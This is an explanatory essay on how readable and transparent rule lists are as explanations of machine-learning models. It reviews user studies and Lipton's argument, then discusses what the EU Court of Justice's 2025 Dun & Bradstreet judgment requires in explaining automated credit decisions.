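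This makes sense if the additional conditions supply a reason. "If the loan is over 40,000, refuse" sounds arbitrary, while "if the loan is over 40,000 and the credit history is under 2 years, refuse" sounds like a policy. But a condition can make a rule more convincing without affecting the decision. Siala and colleagues found many redundant conditions in ordinary trees, and removing them could make some rules less plausible without changing the model's decisions.

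The workers judged individual rules, so their answers don't show that anyone prefers a longer list. They also judged how believable a rule was, not whether they could use it or whether it matched a model.

Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that advise clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations avoided overreliance but lowered trust. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system, in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how it worked.

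Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of rules in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*. They started with a 301-rule model that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Several rules can fire for the same patient. They showed 30 people the results for four realistic patients in three forms: the rules that fired, a chart of the main risk factors, and a list of those factors with percentages.

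Participants rated both summaries as significantly more interpretable and useful than the rules, even though they only had to read the rules for a single patient, not all 301. AI experts and other participants gave similar ratings. The study asked only for ratings, so it didn't measure whether people understood the model any better.

The summaries may also be misleading. Umbrico and colleagues wanted a factor to score higher if it appears in more of the rules that fired, but their formula doesn't always do this. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage fire, and no rule mentions a factor more than once. The formula then gives a factor that appears in one rule a higher score than one that appears in four. A participant could find this ranking very clear and still misunderstand what the rules contain.

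### Lists too long to read

Most of these experiments stopped at about ten rules, so they don't establish the maximum number people can follow. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so the text would stay readable, and argued that people rarely use large trees anyway. Length is only one of several things that can make rules hard to read. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists others, including the number of features and the overlap between rules, and says no complete study of their effects existed yet.

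Lal and Mithal's exact list for the Adult income data has 12,802 rules that predict a high income, and anyone who matches none of them gets the default. If each rule took as long to check as a line did in the alien experiments, confirming that the default applied to one person would take between 3.6 and 13.4 hours. Nobody knows whether the time per rule would stay the same over thousands of rules, and readers would probably get tired or start skipping rules.

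Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that rule lists are not inherently more transparent than neural networks. A model is transparent in one sense if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. By this standard, a long enough rule list is no more transparent than a compact neural network, and may be less so.

The sheepdog network that Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass converted into rules fits this argument, since the exact rule list is 160 times as long as the network. Someone reading the entire model would be better off with the network, at least if they only wanted to reproduce its calculations.

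However, a person can use a list without reading all of it. A computer can find the rule that fires, and the person can then check that rule. Lal and Mithal's rules all use the features in the same order, so one could sort them like words in a dictionary. A reader could then look up a person's nine features in at most nine steps, instead of reading for several hours. For the sheepdog model, following one path of nine slanted conditions takes 36 multiplications, while running the network by hand takes up to 65.

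This reply works best for trees, and for unordered rule sets when a rule fires. In an ordered list, the reader also has to check or trust that no earlier rule applied. If several rules vote, as in ECLAIRE, no single rule determines the answer.

A computer can trace a decision in a ReLU network too, by writing down the exact rule for one input's on/off pattern without building the rest of the list. So a complete list is most useful for questions about the whole model, such as whether any rule refuses people because of their age. A person can search the list for every rule that mentions age, but proving that age never matters may take a program.

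### What a refused customer is entitled to

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused her on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

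An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. Together, these would have almost completely specified how the company calculated her score.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a "detailed description of all the steps" doesn't meet this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and the company must explain even a complicated process. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice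 press release with no legal force, adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used the data.

The judgment's reasoning implies that a company can't meet its duty just by giving a customer a complete list of thousands of rules, though the judgment doesn't mention rule lists or set a maximum length. Such a list may be exact, but it isn't concise, and the customer would have to work out which parts matter. A list of four or five simple rules could meet the duty.

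A short explanation must also be correct. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a surrogate rule that gives a plausible reason the model didn't use. The Court requires a clear account of how one person's data led to a result, not a short, exact account of the whole model, so it doesn't demand the impossible combination of simplicity and exactness that Rao describes.

For credit scoring, the Court said the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. Suppose the bank with the four rules above refuses someone who earns 50,000, has no guarantor and missed no payments. The bank could say, "We would have approved your application if you had earned over 60,000 or had a guarantor." This explanation is exact for that applicant and much shorter than the list of rules.

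The company should work out what would change a decision instead of leaving that to the customer. Questions about this were among the harder ones for readers in both Lage's and Piltaver's experiments, even with short explanations. An exact list of rules can still help the company find the right answer.

A complete list could also help officials who check the company's account. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, the Court requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.
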